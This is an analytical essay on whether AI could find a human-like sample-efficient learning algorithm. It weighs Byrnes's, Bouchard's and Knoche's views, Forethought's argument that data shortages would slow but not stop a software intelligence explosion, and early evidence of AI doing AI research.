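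The last reason is weaker now, because developers' compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. The first reason is very general, and nothing has replaced the transformer yet. A commenter on one of Byrnes's later essays listed several newer designs, including Mamba and RWKV, that match the transformer without clearly beating it, and concluded that most progress comes from scale. Another commenter replied that these designs may have the same limit because they take the same overall approach.

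### Searching for a model that fits the data

Byrnes's third reason was the most specific. His main candidate was analysis by synthesis, in which a learner makes sense of data by searching for a model that could have generated it.

Take a photograph of a cup half hidden by a box. An ordinary image classifier calculates a label from the pixels in a fixed series of steps. Analysis by synthesis guesses the causes, such as a cup, a box in front of it and a lamp on the left. It then works out what picture they would produce, compares that with the photograph and revises the guess. In terms of probability, it looks for the causes that score highest on

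P(causes | data) ∝ P(data | causes) × P(causes)

The first factor on the right is how well the guessed causes explain the data, and the second is how plausible those causes were beforehand. Learning means improving the model that turns causes into data.

Byrnes expects this to take fewer examples because the learner's assumptions are closer to how the world works. A learner that knows about cups and boxes separately doesn't have to see every kind of cup behind every kind of box. It can also learn without new data, as a person can notice something new by imagining an experiment. But the search takes a lot of computation, both to learn the model and to use it.

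Byrnes thinks the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns this way. The hippocampus memorises single events and replays them, and the neocortex gradually absorbs what they have in common. So a person can remember a remark at once, as conversation requires, but take much longer to learn its general lesson.

In 2021 Byrnes expected such algorithms to spread in the coming years. Programs that plan inside a learned model of an Atari game or *Minecraft* are fairly close to what he described, but leading language models still begin by learning to predict tokens. He suspected that GPT-3 did some analysis by synthesis internally, though no one designed it to. If so, part of what he described is already in use, but language models still need tens of trillions of tokens.

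### A gaming chip or a long wait

Byrnes (2025) makes a much bolder prediction in *Foom and Doom 1*. He thinks there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models don't have and never will. Once someone finds it, he guesses, an AI with human-level ability and speed will need only about one consumer gaming graphics chip (GPU), even to train from scratch.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and it changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet it has let people learn to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which evolution prepared them for. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

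The gaming-chip estimate is based on Byrnes's estimate of how much the brain computes. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming chip of the time could run a human-level AI, after a few years of work on making the AI more efficient. He used 10^14 operations a second as a very conservative upper bound on the brain's computation, and Nvidia's RTX 4090 performs about 8.3 × 10^13. In 18 years, the RTX 4090 would perform about 5 × 10^22 operations, a seventh of the number used to train GPT-3.

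A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that the chip reaches this speed only when multiplying dense tables of numbers, whereas the brain's activity is sparse. Memory is a bigger problem. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes, more than 4,000 times what an RTX 4090 holds. Byrnes's estimate therefore works only if an AI can do without most of what the synapses store.

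But an algorithm could be much less efficient than Byrnes estimates and still transform AI. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as it took to train GPT-3. In 2025 that much compute cost around $200,000, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. The best answer to the 2021 question is that researchers can now afford many experiments that each use a human lifetime's worth of compute, which they could not in earlier decades. The commenter thought this alone did not justify more than about a 25 percent chance of AGI within ten years.

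Byrnes also considers the objection that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He answers that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. Alpöge has since proved the hypothesis with Claude's help. That supports Byrnes's claim that a long-sought result can arrive suddenly, but it weakens his prediction that language models will help find the new algorithm only in the way search engines and programming tools do.

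Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, also starts from the premise that today's methods lack something fundamental, but concludes that AGI is probably far off. Bouchard says language models have not helped to solve six problems: data efficiency, planning subtasks within larger tasks, continual learning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. Because nobody knows how to solve all six, Bouchard thinks AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years and considers it hopeless to guess whether AGI is 30 or 120 years away.

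A commenter quotes Byrnes as giving "probably 5 to 25 years", and most of that range is compatible with Bouchard's forecast. Neither has a method for predicting when a more efficient algorithm will be found. Not knowing how to build one is a reason for uncertainty, but it doesn't show that finding it will take long, especially since the brain is proof that one exists.

Bouchard also says that AGI cannot invent itself, because people would first have to build an AI that can invent things, and that those who think such an AI is close misunderstand current systems. In October 2026, a Claude model found the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm without human input. An AI that can invent one kind of algorithm may still fail to invent a better way of learning, but we can no longer rule that out on the general ground that AI can't invent things.

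Samuel Knoche, who wrote the LessWrong post that Byrnes disputes, rejects both conclusions. He thinks the missing pieces are mostly familiar techniques, such as world models, replay and continual learning, that developers have yet to combine at scale. Most of these techniques save data by using more computation for each example, so he expects training an AGI to take at least a thousand times more compute than the best consumer chip can supply. He also doubts that the brain adjusts its connections by a better rule than the usual training algorithm. The rules biologists consider plausible must work without much central coordination, and they have not matched that algorithm on ordinary chips.

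Byrnes replied that his estimate rests mainly on how much the brain computes, and only a little on its sample efficiency. Knoche's evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because a survey of known methods can't show how much compute an unknown one would need. Branwen's proposal in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* might save both data and compute, but nobody has tested it at the scale it requires. Developers planning for the next few years should expect Knoche's pattern, since the compute needs of every method they could adopt today are known. Over a longer period, Byrnes may be right that a method that needs less compute exists, even if one gaming chip can't run it.

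### Leaving the search to AI

AI companies plan to have AI do much of this research. A September 2026 paper from Forethought argues that the plan could work even though today's models learn inefficiently. Its author is probably Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, who makes the same case in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

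The argument depends on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster while the number of chips hardly grows. With today's methods, a developer would need millions of recorded attempts at every job. Forethought expects AI to become superhuman at AI research first, inside a data centre, and then to produce an algorithm that needs as little data as a person does to learn. Developers could then gather enough real data for most jobs in a few months.

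Forethought distinguishes three ways in which a lack of data could hold this up.

| Shortage | What is missing | Example | Expected effect during the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind developers already have | More text like Wikipedia | Little |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of the same skills | An expert's worked solution to a hard problem | Slower progress beyond the best human work |
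| Coverage | Skills absent from the data | How to operate machines in a factory | Slower progress with newly invented methods |

The amount of data matters little in this scheme because better software means getting the same ability from less data and compute. Researchers can also reuse one dataset in every experiment.

Forethought is less confident about the period before an intelligence explosion. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but little data showing good judgment about which experiments to run. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for nearly every part of the job, which could delay the automation of AI research considerably.

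Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that this need for data would certainly slow an explosion. AI research requires skills such as coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters, and much of the knowledge is in individual people's heads. Reed thinks that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, the first attempt to learn from the recordings would fail, and developers would have to work out how to use them. He expects many small delays like this to add up to several years.

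Developers already face one such shortage. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice tasks for AI companies. To build tasks that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, the company needs experts in attacking AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited. McIntyre warns that working too quickly will "just produce slop". However, this evidence is about how companies make data now, and an AI that could write and check its own tasks would need fewer experts.

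### Whether a learning algorithm works outside the data centre

An algorithm that AI develops on software tasks might not work in a hospital or a factory. Forethought replies that trained networks transfer badly between fields but learning algorithms transfer well. A network trained to play chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can master both games. Transformers were first used to process text and now also handle images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved when people lived by hunting, but it can also learn string theory.

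These examples are good evidence that a learning algorithm can work in many fields, but much weaker evidence that it will be equally efficient in all of them. A transformer can learn from images, but it still needs a great many. EfficientZero V2's efficiency varied even among games on the same console. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15, but in *Private Eye* it scored about 100 points, while the human standard is about 70,000.

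The brain is also weaker support for Forethought's argument than it seems. Evolution developed the brain's learning method in the physical world and it also worked for mathematics, whereas Forethought's argument depends on an algorithm developed on a computer working in the physical world. Self-driving cars suggest that this is harder. According to Transformer, the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, while self-driving cars have taken decades to develop because safety and practical limits slow each round of learning.

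On the other hand, companies can select algorithms for how well they transfer to new tasks, which evolution never did. Forethought suggests developing an algorithm on some digital tasks, testing it on very different ones and a few real ones, and repeating this until one transfers well. For example, an algorithm developed on coding and mathematics might have to learn *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and a government computer system. This procedure is sensible, and each round would measure how well the algorithm transfers, but nobody has yet shown that it produces an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person.

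Forethought sees several ways to reach that level and expects some combination to work. It is unsure about training from scratch because nobody knows how much that has improved. It is more hopeful about in-context learning, provided that models can record internal "thoughts" instead of only words. Models can already learn simple games from their input, so there is more evidence for this route than for an entirely new kind of algorithm.

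Even an efficient learner needs some data from each job. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would supply about 300 years of experience. But companies may refuse to share such records, because their private knowledge protects them from competitors. Forethought thinks AI companies could pay well for the records, or train a model that only the company supplying them can use.

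Forethought also gives an example in which paying companies for their data could fail. Three companies that make bread, butter and cheese earn $1 each. The industry would earn $9 if all three sold their data but only $5 if two did, so the third could demand the $4 difference. Splitting $9 three ways would leave at least one company with no more than $3, so that company would do better to hold out, and the deal could collapse. Despite this, Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

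### Better data than people can make

Forethought expects progress to slow during the explosion when training data has to be better than the best human work. Developers now improve their data largely by filtering out bad text and paying experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI is better than such experts, it will have no better human work to copy.

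An AI would then have to make better examples itself, perhaps by thinking for a long time about a problem and training its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Developers can also set problems that no person can solve, as long as they can check the answers. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are good evidence that AI can go beyond human work where checking is easy, but there is no comparable evidence for research judgment. Forethought adds that data in many fields has been approaching the human limit for some time, so if software progress has not slowed in those fields, the limit probably has little effect.

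Forethought calls the second problem a "paradigm tax". Models are good at working with transformers because people have written millions of articles, answers and programs about them. When AI invents a replacement, there will be no such literature, and a few papers by the inventor will not make up for the lack. AI might match human researchers at existing methods, invent better ones, and then be worse than people at using them.

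Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies partly supports this, since models could rarely use a fact that appeared in only one wording in their training data. Models would probably also need many descriptions and examples to learn a new method, but the same experiment suggests that AI could write these variations itself. Models can also work from a paper in their input without training on it. The tax is therefore plausible, but it may be smaller than Forethought fears.

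People face a similar disadvantage, since nobody has much experience with a newly invented method. Forethought expects AI to eventually become better than people at learning new methods, because thousands of copies can practise at once and share what they learn.

### Slower steps and later acceleration

Forethought concludes that these problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the lack of human data makes each step take 50 percent longer, the first takes six months and the second one and a half, so the second is still four times as fast.

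This follows only if the handicap is about the same at every step. Forethought's reason is that AI cannot draw on superior human data at either step, so both lose the same help. That is reasonable for the handicap on quality, but the handicap on new methods could grow as AI's inventions build on one another and move further from anything people have written about. In this example, the second step would be slower than the first only if the handicap more than quadrupled between them. If each new method instead added a fixed delay of three months for real experiments, however able the AI was, the steps would take seven and four months, and no later step could take less than three. Forethought says it would be surprised if the two problems it describes more than doubled the length of the explosion, but it has no measurements to support that limit.

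One reader of the paper suspects that the explosion can't start without the sample-efficient algorithm it is supposed to produce. As methods change, a researcher has to keep relearning which ideas are worth trying, often from only a few results, and this takes sample efficiency. Forethought answers a similar objection by saying that people would keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce. Without people, AI would have to rely on constant checking and a lot of thought. Good notes might be enough to keep a model's judgment up to date, but the longest tests so far cover about a week's work, so nobody knows whether a model could do this through months of rapid change.

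Acceleration also depends on an assumption that has nothing to do with data. Davidson and Eth (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI doing AI research could overcome diminishing returns. In the usual model of this process,

growth rate of software ∝ (research effort)^λ / (software level)^β

A larger λ means extra effort helps more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster. If AI does all the research, better software increases research effort in proportion, so growth speeds up only if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

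A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives figures for a leading laboratory, with growth rates of 1.1 for software, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for researchers. Compute accounts for about two thirds of the research effort, so

r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That is just below the threshold. But in a software intelligence explosion, compute stays almost fixed and only the number of researchers grows. The relevant figure is then about a third as large, or 0.3. By this estimate, AI would speed up research, but progress would not keep accelerating on its own.

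The calculation assumes that extra thought can replace experiments only up to a fixed rate, which may be wrong for researchers much better than human ones. However, Forethought accepts that a shortage of compute could "very plausibly" block an explosion, and says only that this would not be a data problem. Its conclusion about data may therefore be right even if the explosion never happens.

Finding a sample-efficient algorithm doesn't require runaway acceleration, though. If AI only doubled the pace of research, ten years of work would take five. The case for expecting such an algorithm is therefore stronger than the case for expecting runaway acceleration.

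### What AI research by AI looks like so far

Forethought dates the start of the explosion to the point when a company's AIs alone could make as much research progress as its people alone. It roughly estimates that people and AIs together would then do about ten times as much work as the people alone, that software would improve about three times as fast, and that AI overall would improve about twice as fast.

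Cotra infers from METR's investigation that AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. If both estimates are right, Anthropic may be near Forethought's starting point. But the doubling might come from AI quickly writing code for people who still make the important decisions, in which case the AIs alone would achieve much less.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark goes further, writing in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he now believes AI research "will be end-to-end automated". Later that year, Clark reported that 1,337 employees from all the major Western AI laboratories had asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Clark and these employees see the work up close, but their views do not show how likely AI is to discover a new learning algorithm.

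The available results on learning methods are modest. AI agents in the Prime Intellect contest improved the record by only 2 percent, mostly by adjusting an existing method. Jerry Han's study found that better datasets have contributed more to pretraining than better network designs. AI could therefore speed up progress a great deal by filtering text and writing practice tasks, without bringing a new way of learning much closer. Reed told Transformer that inventing new approaches is probably what a very good automated researcher would be worse at.

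The 3-SAT result is a reason to doubt Reed's prediction, since Claude found an algorithm that specialists had thought unlikely to exist. Sample efficiency is also easier to check than most research goals, because an AI can train a small model on a fixed amount of text and measure the loss within hours. It is harder to know whether the gain will last at full scale, where a test can cost many millions of dollars and methods such as repeating text help much less.

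Patel (2025) argued in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies' plans are contradictory, because if AI that learns like a person is close, the whole approach of training models on tasks with checkable answers is "doomed". The companies' spending on such tasks suggests that they do not expect to replace today's methods immediately. But it is also consistent with their stated plan, because finding efficient models may require inefficient ones that are good at research.

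In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel left open whether models that learn inefficiently could solve the remaining problems. He complained that people either dismissed the idea or assumed that "God pops out the other end". In later essays he concluded that models probably could, largely because of their success in mathematics. That success shows that models can find surprising algorithms when a proof can confirm the result. The evidence would be much more direct if AI agents competing in the one-hour track of the Slowrun contest, where both text and compute are limited, found a method that needed a tenth as much text and still worked on a much larger model.
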